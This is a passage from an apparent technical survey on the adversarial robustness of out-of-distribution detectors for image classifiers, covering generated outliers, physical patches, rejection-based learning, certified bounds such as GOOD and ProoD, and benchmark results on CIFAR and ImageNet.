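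A reviewer has to judge what each altered image shows, not how much it resembles the training data. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* defines near-OOD samples as perceptually similar to ID samples but semantically different. For example, a generated viceroy butterfly is a valid OOD input for a classifier trained on monarchs, although a reviewer may need some expertise to tell the two species apart.

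### Searching through plausible variations

Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, limit the attacker to variations that could plausibly occur. Their method, Evaluation-via-Generation (EvG), uses a function g that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture. The attacker may choose any z within set limits, and the resulting pictures form what they call a variation model. They use three of these:

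- The affine model rotates, shifts, scales and slants an existing OOD picture. It can rotate the picture by up to 45 degrees and shift it by up to 10 pixels, almost a third of its width.
- The colour model changes an existing picture's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Halving the brightness moves a pixel value of 200 to 100, over twelve times as far as a budget of 8/255 allows.
- The GAN model creates new pictures with StyleGAN2, an image generator that Yoon and colleagues trained on the OOD set. It takes a list of 64 numbers and doesn't start from an existing picture.

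The next step is to find the z whose picture has the lowest OOD score. A search that only ever moves downhill can get stuck at a point where every small step raises the score, although a much lower score exists elsewhere. EvG instead samples from a distribution that favours low scores:

$$p(z) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{s(g(z))}{T}\right)$$

T is a temperature, which Yoon and colleagues set to 1 after rescaling the scores so that ID scores have a standard deviation of 1. The Metropolis–Hastings sampler proposes a small random change to z at each step. It always accepts a change that lowers the score, and it accepts one that raises the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ). It accepts a rise of 1 about 37% of the time and a rise of 3 about 5%, which lets the search leave a local minimum.

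Each search in this black-box attack runs for 2,000 steps and keeps the lowest-scoring picture it visits. Yoon and colleagues run 5,000 searches per test, or 10 million steps in total.

They report AUROC on the pictures found, and for the GAN model they add a worst-case measure called MinRank. MinRank is the number of ID test pictures, out of 10,000, that score lower than the lowest OOD score any search found. It is 10,000 for a perfect detector and 0 if the detector gives even one OOD picture a lower OOD score than every ID picture.

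### What happened to detectors that had looked robust

Yoon and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as ID data and tested 11 detectors that had an AUROC above 93% on unaltered house numbers from SVHN. They also used celebrity faces from CelebA as OOD data. For comparison, they ran a black-box norm-bounded attack with an L∞ budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255. The table gives the AUROC of six detectors, using house numbers in every column except the last.

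| Detector | Unaltered | Norm-bounded | Affine | Colour | GAN | GAN, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 99.6% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 97.4% | 61.6% | 77.1% |
| Outlier Exposure | 99.7% | 56.6% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| ACET | 96.6% | 90.5% | 75.3% | 86.8% | 42.5% | 63.1% |
| GOOD | 94.3% | 71.4% | 56.5% | 66.4% | 51.5% | 57.0% |
| CSI | 99.8% | 63.0% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% | 48.4% |
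| Mahalanobis | 99.3% | 58.1% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% | 4.6% |

The survey by Karunanayake and colleagues lists ATOM's AUROC under EvG as 69.35%, which equals the average of its two GAN results. ATOM was trained against norm-bounded attacks, and its performance barely dropped under this one, though the attack was weaker than the one in ATOM's own tests. Outlier Exposure, which has no such training, lost more than 40 points. Yet the two detectors did about equally well on GAN house numbers, so ATOM's training gave it no clear advantage there.

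GOOD trains a network to have a certified bound on its confidence within an L∞ budget, but rotating and shifting the images reduced its AUROC to 56.5%. Yoon and colleagues conclude that robustness to one kind of attack need not extend to others. CSI, which learns from images without labels, did far better on affine and colour changes, and Yoon and colleagues suggest this is because its training includes similar changes. CSI also had the best result on GAN-generated house numbers, but it fell below 50% on GAN-generated faces.

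The worst cases are more severe than the AUROC figures suggest. ATOM's MinRank fell from 6,203 on unaltered house numbers to 1,522 on GAN ones. A threshold low enough to reject every GAN picture would also reject about 85% of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with about 38% for a threshold that rejects every unaltered house number.

The GAN AUROC figures also depend on how well the search works. All 5,000 searches explore the same set of pictures, so perfect searches would all find the same worst one. ATOM's AUROC would then be its MinRank divided by 10,000, or about 15% at most. The measured 61.6% is higher because many searches stopped at less damaging pictures.

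The results table has no column for randomly generated GAN pictures, so it doesn't show how much of the fall comes from the search and how much from using generated pictures at all.

The search also showed that the Mahalanobis detector confidently accepted pink and cyan pictures, while ACET tended to accept faces with a certain expression. Pictures that fooled one detector often fooled others of a similar design, but Outlier Exposure and CSI each caught the other's worst cases. Combining two different detectors like these might therefore help, although an attacker could search for pictures that fool both.

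Yoon and colleagues rely mainly on their choice of variation model to keep the pictures OOD. A rotated house number is still a house number, and CIFAR-10 has no class for numbers or people. The GAN model is less reliable, because the search sometimes reached values of z that produced noise instead of a realistic picture. Yoon and colleagues could not prevent this, but they kept the noise in the test because they could tell it was not ID.

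Those pictures are valid OOD inputs, but they are not the plausible variations of house numbers that the test was meant to cover. The check would also be harder for near-OOD classes, because a generator could produce a picture that belongs to a training class. Someone still has to choose the OOD set for EvG, and Yoon and colleagues note that even a perfect result would not show that a detector can catch every outlier.

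### Physical patches

An attacker who can't edit the image file may still be able to put a printed patch on the object. Like masked PGD, a patch can change the pixels in one region by any amount, so a limit on how much each pixel can change doesn't describe this attack well.

*REAP* (Hingun, 2023) reports that researchers usually test patch attacks either by attaching real patches to a few objects or by adding simulated patches to digital images, and that both methods have major drawbacks. Real-world tests are the most accurate but too expensive to run on a large scale.

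In *Robustness Benchmarking of Image Classifiers for Physical Adversarial Attack Detection*, Ojaswee and Agarwal selected 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from COCO, a set of everyday scenes. They digitally added each of ten patches separately to every photograph, which gave 40,000 patched images alongside the 4,000 unpatched originals. Each patch is designed to make a classifier give one particular label, such as "banana" or "typewriter". The patches come from an existing collection whose makers varied them during training so that they would also work in the real world.

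Ojaswee and Agarwal then fine-tuned four networks to tell patched photographs from clean ones. They trained each network on one ImageNet patch at a time and tested it on all ten. The table shows accuracy averaged over the ten training patches. The COCO column is for networks trained only on ImageNet photographs and has no result for NASMobileNet.

| Network | ImageNet | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Xception | 78.2% | 71.6% |
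| VGG16 | 75.2% | 73.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.8% | 70.2% |
| NASMobileNet | 70.6% | – |

These averages include the patch that the network had seen in training, so they understate the drop in accuracy on unseen ones. NASMobileNet was only 3% less accurate on unseen patches than on seen ones, but on seen patches it was at least 17.4% less accurate than the other networks. If these are percentage points, the other three networks were right on more than 90% of pictures with a seen patch and on only about 68% to 77% of those with an unseen one.

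In *Benchmarking Image Classifiers for Physical Out-of-Distribution Examples Detection*, Ojaswee and colleagues (2023) also found unseen patches hard to defend against. Karunanayake and colleagues list this work under robust OOD detection, with a detection rate of 69.59%.

Detecting patches is a different task from detecting new classes. By the membership rule, a photograph of a dog with a patch in one corner is an attacked ID input that the detector should accept. The networks instead learned to flag the patch, whatever else the picture showed. Their drop in performance on unseen patches is good evidence that patch detectors generalise poorly, but it doesn't show how often a patch would make an OOD detector accept an image from a new class, such as a mailbox.

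### Learning with arbitrary test inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues study what a learner can still guarantee when the attacker can choose any test inputs. Their classifier has two labels, such as "stop sign" and "not a stop sign", and can reject inputs.

No learner can guarantee few errors on arbitrary inputs if it has to label all of them. It may have no basis for labelling an input far from the training data, and an attacker who finds a single error can submit that input repeatedly, driving the error rate to 100%. Judging each input separately doesn't prevent this repetition attack, because the repeated input may look normal on its own. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give the learner the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it rejects any.

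A simple case shows how the batch of test inputs helps. Suppose inputs are numbers, and the correct label is "yes" inside some unknown interval and "no" outside it. If every training example is a "no", the interval must lie in a gap between training examples or beyond the outermost ones. The learner rejects the test inputs in any gap that contains more than k of them and answers "no" for the rest. The interval fits in only one gap, so the learner makes at most k errors.

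Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other kinds of classifier:

1. It trains an ordinary classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. It looks for another classifier c of the same kind that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs not yet rejected.
3. It rejects every input on which h and c disagree, then returns to step 2. It stops when no such c disagrees with h on more than a set share of the test inputs.

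The method works because the correct labelling is one of the candidates for c. If h mislabelled too many of the accepted test inputs, the correct labelling would disagree with h on all of them, and Rejectron could not stop. For example, if an attacker fills the batch with copies of one picture that h mislabels, Rejectron has to reject them. It also never rejects a training example, so it will rarely reject new inputs of the same kind.

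The guarantee assumes that the attacker starts with n ordinary test inputs, z, and replaces any number of them to create the batch x̃. The attacker knows the training data, the correct labels, h and the algorithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every possible x̃:

$$\mathrm{err}(\tilde{x}) \le b \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{rej}(z) \le b, \qquad b = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

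Here err(x̃) is the share of the batch that the learner accepts and labels wrongly, and rej(z) is the share of the original inputs that it would reject. The number of training examples is also n. The VC dimension d measures the classifiers' flexibility as the largest number of inputs they can label in every possible way, which is 2 for intervals. With d = 2, n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, b is about 7.6%.

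The guarantee covers both natural and attacked inputs because it holds for every batch at once, and the proof doesn't depend on how the batch was produced. The order of events also matters, because the attacker chooses the batch after seeing h, but the learner sees the batch before deciding what to reject. In the usual attack on an OOD detector, the detector is fixed before the attacker chooses the inputs.

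The share of an altered batch that the learner rejects is at most b plus the share of inputs that the attacker changed. This limit rises with the number of changed inputs, as it should, because the attacker may have replaced the whole batch. If the attacker changes 30% of the batch in the example above, the learner rejects at most about 38% of it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also tested a version called URejectron, which decides what to reject without using labels, on handwritten lower-case letters. In one experiment, they filled part of the test set with repeated copies of letters that the classifier got wrong. In another, they mixed in capital letters, a natural change. The simplest version of URejectron was highly accurate on the letters it accepted and rejected mostly the repeated letters or the capitals.

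The guarantee limits wrong labels, whereas most OOD detectors aim to limit accepted OOD inputs. A learner that accepts a mailbox and labels it "not a stop sign" has therefore made no error. The guarantee also assumes that the correct labelling never changes and that some classifier of the chosen kind matches it exactly. If the best available classifier has an error rate of η on both the training and test data, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below a constant multiple of √η. For an η of 1%, √η is 10%.

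Because the learner needs a batch of test inputs, it suits a website that reviews its uploads once a day better than a car that must react to a sign at once. Halving the guaranteed rate also requires roughly four times as many training examples and four times as many test inputs, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this in general. With 50,000 training examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, b exceeds 100% once the VC dimension passes about 1,500. Modern image networks have millions of weights and generally a far higher VC dimension, so the formula provides no guarantee for them.

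## How close a measured attack comes to the worst case

The false positive rate under attack is defined by the most harmful allowed change, but an actual search may not find that change. A weak attack therefore makes the detector look more robust and the test set look easier than they really are. Certified bounds limit the worst case from above by proving that no change within the budget can do more than a given amount of damage.

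### How far an attack can fall short

In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) attacked the ATOM networks that Chen and colleagues had trained. They used an L∞ budget of 0.01, less than a third of the 8/255 that Chen and colleagues used for training and testing.

| ID data | OOD data | ATOM's AUROC, natural | ATOM's AUROC, attacked at 0.01 |
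|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 93.7% | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.6% | 8.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN classrooms | 99.7% | 40.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smooth noise | 99.6% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.3% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 93.6% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN classrooms | 97.5% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Smooth noise | 98.5% | 15.0% |

Three teams have attacked ATOM with CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers from SVHN as OOD data. Yoon and colleagues' black-box attack, which also had a budget of 0.01, left its AUROC at 99.2%. In Chen and colleagues' tests, ATOM accepted under 1% of the attacked house numbers. Meinke and colleagues' attack cut its AUROC to 8.6%. Because a rejected picture scores higher than at least 95% of ID pictures, this AUROC means that ATOM accepted at least about 91% of the attacked house numbers.

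On CIFAR-100, Chen and colleagues reported an AUROC of 93.68% on SVHN both with and without a norm-bounded attack. Meinke and colleagues found almost the same natural AUROC, 93.6%, but only 0.2% under the new attack, so the original search had evidently made no progress.

The stronger norm-bounded attack weakens the earlier evidence that corrupted inputs can be harder to detect than norm-bounded ones. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, ATOM accepted about 52% of corrupted house numbers as ID. This was far more than it accepted under the original norm-bounded attack, but under the stronger one it accepted at least 91%.

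When CIFAR-10 was the ID data, ACET's AUROC under the new attack was between 80.5% and 98.3% on the same four kinds of OOD data, but with CIFAR-100 it was at most 2.1%. A weak attack can therefore give a roughly correct estimate of the worst case for one network and a completely wrong one for another trained by the same method.

### What makes an attack strong or weak

Adding steps to an attack usually reveals more damage, but the size of the gain is a poor guide to how much damage remains undiscovered. The longer PGD attack by Chen and colleagues raised ATOM's average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by only about six points, so a tester could easily have concluded that the search was almost finished.

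An attack can also miss a harmful change if its steps are so large that they jump over it, or so small that the attack ends before reaching it. Meinke and colleagues used a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with 500 steps and five restarts. They also ran a second PGD attack from seven starting points and a black-box attack with 5,000 queries per picture. They kept the most damaging result for each picture, so the combined result is at least as strong as that of any single attack.

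Karunanayake and colleagues note that attacks on a detector tend to follow the gradient of the OOD score. This gradient can be zero for the detectors here because they use ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If every neuron in one layer has a negative input, small changes to the image don't affect the output. PGD then has no direction to follow, although another change within the budget may still fool the detector.

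Attacks can get stuck where a network's output is flat, and this problem is worse for attacks on OOD inputs than for attacks on a classifier. A useful classifier has to respond to differences between ID pictures, so its output is unlikely to be flat all around one of them. A detector trained on outliers learns to give the same low confidence across a whole region, so its output there can be completely flat. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) found that attacks on networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, often got stuck for this reason. They added other starting points, including altered pictures that had fooled other networks. Without those pictures, one of their comparison methods would have looked much more robust than it was.

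Attacks adapted to a particular detector can find failures that standard attacks miss, so a good result against standard attacks alone is weak evidence of robustness.

Two careful attacks can give different results. Bitterwolf and colleagues, and later Meinke and colleagues, tested a network trained with GOOD, the method introduced in the 2020 paper, using CIFAR-10 as ID data, CIFAR-100 as OOD data and a budget of 0.01. The first attack reduced the AUROC to 48.2%, the second only to 63.9%. Both teams probably tested the same network, because their papers give almost the same certified bound for it, 42.3% and 42.5%. Each team attacked 1,000 pictures, and differences between the samples are unlikely to explain a gap of almost 16 points. The earlier attack may have done better because it reused pictures that had fooled other networks.

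### Limits on both sides

For an OOD picture z, the worst case is the lowest OOD score that any allowed change can produce. An attack finds some changed picture with a score ŝ(z), which can't be lower than this minimum. A certificate supplies a number s̲(z) that can't be higher than it. If x is a random ID picture, the probabilities follow the same order:

$$\underbrace{\Pr[\underline{s}(z) > s(x)]}_{\text{guaranteed AUROC}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\Pr\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Omega(z)} s(z+\delta) > s(x)\Big]}_{\text{worst-case AUROC}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\Pr[\hat{s}(z) > s(x)]}_{\text{attacked AUROC}}$$

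These definitions give credit only when the detector ranks a pair of in- and out-of-distribution inputs correctly, not when their scores tie. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend this because giving ties half credit would award 50% to a detector that gives every input the same score. If ties earned no credit, ROWL's AUROC under Chen and colleagues' norm-bounded attack would fall from 49.49% to about 0.02%.

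ATOM, ACET and Outlier Exposure all have a guaranteed AUROC of 0% because the certification method gives no meaningful lower bound for them. Their worst-case AUROC could lie anywhere from zero to the value measured under attack.

### Interval bound propagation

Bitterwolf et al. and Meinke et al. obtain their guarantees by interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP replaces each pixel value with the range of values the attacker could give it, then works out the range of every neuron, layer by layer.

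Take a "picture" with two pixels, both 0.5, and a budget of 0.1. Each pixel can then be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose the detector has two ReLU neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). The difference is between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so h₁ is between 0 and 0.2.
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5). The sum is between 0.8 and 1.2, so h₂ is between 0.3 and 0.7.

Let the OOD score be s = h₂ − h₁. The unaltered picture scores 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. IBP subtracts the largest h₁ from the smallest h₂ to get a lower bound of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so no allowed change can push the score below 0.1.

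The true minimum is 0.3, for example at pixel values (0.4, 0.4). IBP's limit is lower because it treats the two neurons as independent. The smallest h₂ requires pixel values (0.4, 0.4) and the largest h₁ requires (0.6, 0.4), and no picture can have both.

Suppose an attack stops at (0.5, 0.45), where the score is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.4. The table compares the result with two ID pictures.

| ID picture's score | Guaranteed limit (0.1) | True minimum (0.3) | Attack's result (0.4) |
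|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Not proven | OOD picture scores higher | OOD picture scores higher |
| 0.35 | Not proven | OOD picture scores lower | OOD picture scores higher |

The guaranteed AUROC is too pessimistic about the first ID picture, and the attacked AUROC is too optimistic about the second.

For a full layer with weights W and biases b, IBP uses the positive weights W⁺ and the negative weights W⁻ separately:

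$$\overline{h} = \sigma(W^{+}\,\overline{x} + W^{-}\,\underline{x} + b), \qquad \underline{h} = \sigma(W^{+}\,\underline{x} + W^{-}\,\overline{x} + b)$$

Here σ is the ReLU function, and lines above and below a symbol mark its upper and lower limits. The calculation is fast enough to run during training. But treating neurons as independent widens the gap between the limits, and this extra width tends to build up from layer to layer, so the limits become useless for most deep networks unless training keeps the gap narrow.

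### How GOOD limits confidence

GOOD, short for Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection, uses the softmax score, so an attacker wants to make the classifier confident about an OOD picture. IBP gives an upper limit u_kl on how far the logit of class k can exceed that of class l. With K classes, the confidence for any altered picture x′ within the budget is then at most:

$$\max_k\, p_k(x') \;\le\; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-u_{kl}}}, \qquad u_{kk} = 0$$

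With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%. If no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or about 23%. If the limit is 5 instead, the bound rises to about 94% and is almost useless. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, the confidence of a GOOD network trained on CIFAR-10 was guaranteed to stay below 22.7% for every change up to 0.01.

GOOD trains the network to classify the ID pictures while reducing these limits for pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, so the network learns weights for which IBP works well. Bitterwolf and colleagues increase the budget and the penalty gradually because applying the full penalty from the start can make the network give uniform predictions for every input.

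GOOD₁₀₀ applies the worst-case penalty to every outlier. GOOD₈₀ applies it to the 80% of outliers in each batch with the lowest worst-case loss and penalises the rest only in their unaltered form. This matters for CIFAR-10 because some Tiny Images outliers show CIFAR-10 classes, and penalising them also lowers the network's confidence on real in-distribution images.

These are the AUROC results for GOOD₁₀₀ on a selection of OOD sets:

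| ID data and budget | OOD data | Natural | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | SVHN | 75.5% | 58.9% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | LSUN classrooms | 75.2% | 61.5% | 61.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | Uniform noise | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| SVHN, 0.03 | CIFAR-100 | 99.6% | 97.7% | 97.3% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.0% |
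| MNIST, 0.3 | Handwritten letters | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |

The survey by Karunanayake and colleagues reports an AUROC of 68.58% under attack and a guaranteed AUROC of 67.78% for GOOD, at a budget of 0.01. These figures equal the averages of the four CIFAR-10 rows, and the noise row raises them a lot. Without that row, the averages are about 58.4% and 57.4%, which better describe GOOD's performance on photographs.

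For FROB, another detector with a guarantee, the survey lists an AUROC of 86.00% under attack and a guaranteed AUROC of 71.80% at the same budget. The guarantee is higher than GOOD's average, but FROB's worst-case AUROC could lie anywhere between those two figures, a range of about 14 points. For work by Berrada and colleagues, the survey lists a guaranteed AUROC above the attacked one. A guaranteed AUROC can't exceed the attacked one, so the two figures can't both be right for the same test. Berrada and colleagues applied a different verification method to ACET networks, and according to Meinke and colleagues, its guarantees were significantly weaker than those from training with IBP.

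### How ProoD separates the guarantee from the classifier

GOOD needs a simple, rather shallow network, because IBP's limits become too wide in deeper ones. ProoD, the method of Meinke and colleagues, uses two networks instead. An ordinary deep classifier gives class probabilities p(y | x, ID), and a small five-layer network, the discriminator, estimates the probability p(ID | x) that the picture is ID. ProoD combines them as follows:

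$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, \mathrm{ID})\; p(\mathrm{ID} \mid x) + \frac{1}{K}\,\big(1 - p(\mathrm{ID} \mid x)\big)$$

If the discriminator gives a picture a probability near 1 of being OOD, each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K, whatever the classifier outputs. The classifier can give a class a probability of at most 1, so the combined confidence is at most 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · p(ID | x). If there are ten classes and IBP proves that p(ID | x) stays below 0.2 for every allowed change, the combined confidence stays below 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%, even if an attacker completely controls the classifier's output.

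Only the small network needs IBP. Meinke and colleagues train it to accept unaltered ID pictures and to reject outliers under the worst change IBP allows, then freeze it and train the classifier. On natural OOD pictures the classifier already has low confidence, and under attack the discriminator limits the damage. They report these AUROC values for a budget of 0.01:

| ID data | OOD data | Natural | Attacked | Guaranteed |
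|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN classrooms | 100.0% | 59.7% | 58.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smooth noise | 99.9% | 38.8% | 38.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.6% | 17.4% | 17.3% |
| ImageNet photographs of nine animal types | Flowers | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| ImageNet photographs of nine animal types | Aircraft | 99.8% | 67.9% | 67.4% |

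### Reading the gap

The worst-case AUROC lies between the two values, so a small gap means that the tester knows it almost exactly. The detector can still lack robustness. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, ProoD has a poor worst-case AUROC on CIFAR-10 pictures, between 17.3% and 17.4%.

A wide gap between the attack result and the certified bound can come from a weak attack, a loose certificate or both. For GOOD₈₀ on CIFAR-100 pictures, the weaker of the two attacks left a gap of about 21 points, and the stronger one removed roughly three-quarters of it, so most of the gap came from the weakness of the first attack. For GOOD₁₀₀ on handwritten letters, the gap is 50 points, and the results don't show how much of it comes from the attack and how much from the certificate.

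The gap between a detector's attacked and guaranteed AUROC can vary widely across OOD sets. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, ProoD's gap is at most 1.4 points on the four sets in the table, but on uniform noise its attacked AUROC is 94.7% and its guaranteed AUROC is 35.0%. Meinke and colleagues suspect that a stronger attack would lower the attacked AUROC on uniform noise.

A detector that ignored the picture and scored it at random would have a worst-case AUROC of 50%, because no change to the picture could affect its score. By comparison, ProoD's guarantees for CIFAR-10 range from 38.2% to 58.3%. These are much higher than Outlier Exposure's attacked AUROC, which was at most 2.7% on the same sets, but they are too low for reliable detection.

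### What a certificate costs

GOOD's guarantee comes with lower performance on natural inputs, and the size of the drop depends on how many outliers the worst-case penalty covers. These AUROC values use CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data.

| Share of outliers with the worst-case penalty | Natural | Guaranteed at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| 40% | 89.6% | 24.8% |
| 60% | 88.6% | 34.9% |
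| 80% | 85.6% | 42.3% |
| 95% | 80.3% | 50.8% |
| 100% | 70.0% | 54.2% |

The first 60% of outliers add 35 points to the guarantee and lower natural AUROC by about four points, while the last 5% add three points to the guarantee and lower natural AUROC by ten. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider 80% the best compromise for CIFAR-10.

They also claim that GOOD barely reduces classification accuracy. This is true compared with an ordinary network of the same design, since both classify 90.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. But an ordinary ResNet-18, which is too deep for GOOD's limits to work well, reaches 95.01%. When Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100 with its developers' CIFAR-10 settings, accuracy stayed below 25%.

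ProoD avoids most of this loss. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 94.99%, and its natural AUROC is close to that of Outlier Exposure, slightly lower on CIFAR-100 images (89.8% against 91.1%) and slightly higher on SVHN. The combined system has a weaker guarantee than its discriminator alone (a guaranteed AUROC of 46.1% against 57.1% on CIFAR-100 images), but the discriminator's natural AUROC is only 62.9%.

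### What a certificate leaves open

At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, ProoD guarantees almost nothing. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, its guaranteed upper bound on FPR95 is 99.9% or 100% on all four OOD sets. The worst case is close to this bound, because the attack pushed FPR95 to at least 98.7%. Outlier Exposure reached at least 99.0% under the same attack, so ProoD has practically no advantage at this threshold.

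ProoD's much better AUROC is compatible with this. An attacked house number outscores about 54% of ID pictures on average, so rejecting it would mean rejecting nearly half of all ID pictures too. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods they tested gives a useful guarantee on FPR95.

The certificates cover only L∞ changes within the budget. Tripling the budget to 8/255 lowers ProoD's guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-100 pictures modestly, from 46.1% to 39.2%. Randomised smoothing can give guarantees for L2 budgets, but none of these certificates covers fog, rotation or generated pictures.

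ProoD also has a guarantee about inputs extremely far from the training data. Standard ReLU networks become more and more confident as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction. ProoD forces the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative, so ProoD's confidence falls to 1/K instead if a mild mathematical condition holds. The guarantee does not cover the wide range between a change of 0.01 and an infinitely distant input, which includes most visible alterations.

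Neither method protects against the inlier attack. Meinke and colleagues leave it out on purpose, because robustness around ID pictures usually lowers accuracy.

### Four levels of evaluation

Lorenz and colleagues suggest a different way to judge how much a test with adversarial attacks proves. They use four levels of testing, which start with a basic check and end with attacks designed for the detector.

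| Level | What the researcher should do | What the level describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use strong attacks and avoid settings that weaken them | The attack |
| 2 | Move from CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 to more realistic data, such as ImageNet-1K, and other networks | The data and the network |
| 3 | Develop a countermeasure to the attack | The defence |
| 4 | Use attacks adapted to the detector, or altered OOD inputs that it takes for ID | The attack and its target |

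The levels mostly describe the test, although they are meant to show how robust a detector is. None of them sets a score that a detector must reach, so a detector that accepts 5% of attacked inputs and one that accepts 95% can both complete level 4. Level 3 does concern the detector, since it requires a countermeasure, but it sets no standard for how well the countermeasure must work.

A test can also meet one level without meeting those before it. Fort attacked the detector's score, as level 4 requires, but used CIFAR images, which level 2 advises against. Lorenz and colleagues tested on ImageNet-1K but attacked only the classifier.

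Level 1 also does not define a strong attack. The paper advises against FGSM because it takes a single step and is therefore less effective than PGD. FGSM is less effective against the classifier, but the Mahalanobis detector did far worse on FGSM images than on PGD images, so leaving out FGSM would hide one of the detector's weaknesses.

The paper recommends at least level 1 for every new detector and doesn't regard level 4 as the ultimate goal. That is reasonable if the only concern is an attacker who ignores the detector. ATOM's results show that stopping early is risky when the attacker targets the detector, since even the longer attack by ATOM's developers failed to reveal most of the damage on SVHN.

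## Whether success on natural inputs carries over to attacked ones

A detector's results on natural OOD inputs poorly predict its results under attack. Defences can improve results under attack, but they lower AUROC on natural inputs by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 20 points.

### The same detectors under four tests

In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) tested a wide range of detectors with no attack, only the ID inputs attacked, only the OOD inputs attacked, and both attacked. They ran PGD on the OOD score itself, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as ID data, averaged over eight OOD sets that include handwritten digits, scenes, flowers and birds.

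| Detector | Natural | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| Vision transformer, softmax | 97.5% | 44.8% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenGAN | 97.1% | 47.3% | 42.5% | 26.6% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |
| ALOE, softmax | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| HAT, OpenMax | 82.1% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% |

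OpenGAN trains a network to separate ID features from outliers, some of which a second network generates. HAT (helper-based adversarial training) trains a classifier on attacked ID images while trying to preserve its accuracy. OpenMax is a score computed by recalibrating the classifier's probabilities. ATD is the team's own detector.

The four detectors with the best natural results all fall below 50% when either the ID or the OOD inputs are attacked. ATOM's results show why both attacks need testing. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, it scores 72.8% when only the OOD inputs are attacked, close to ATD's 73.9%, but 8.9% when only the ID inputs are. ATOM trains on attacked outliers and unaltered ID images, so it is defended only against attacks on OOD inputs.

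On the vision transformer, attacks on ID inputs degrade the Mahalanobis score more than attacks on OOD inputs do, while the opposite holds for the softmax score. A likely reason for the Mahalanobis result is that a distance can grow without limit but can't fall below zero, so it is easier to push an ID image away from its class than to bring an OOD image closer to a class than the ID images already are.

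These comparisons mix different networks and training methods. The HAT network allows a cleaner test, because Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran four scores on it:

| Score on the HAT network | Natural | Both attacked, 4/255 | Both attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis | 87.8% | 57.3% | 25.8% |
| OpenMax | 82.1% | 63.3% | 41.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 78.9% | 57.9% | 36.9% |
| Softmax | 77.0% | 54.1% | 32.5% |

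The relative Mahalanobis score is the best of the four on natural inputs and the worst under adversarial perturbations of size 8/255. In Fort's experiment at 1/255, it was more robust than the others, so a ranking of detectors under attack applies only to the perturbation size at which it was measured.

The gap between detectors also depends on the attack budget. When both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs are attacked, the vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score falls from 99.5% to 0.4% at 4/255, so a larger budget can barely lower it further. ATD falls only 6 points at 4/255, to 88.3%, but loses another 19 by 8/255.

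### Near-OOD and far-OOD inputs under attack

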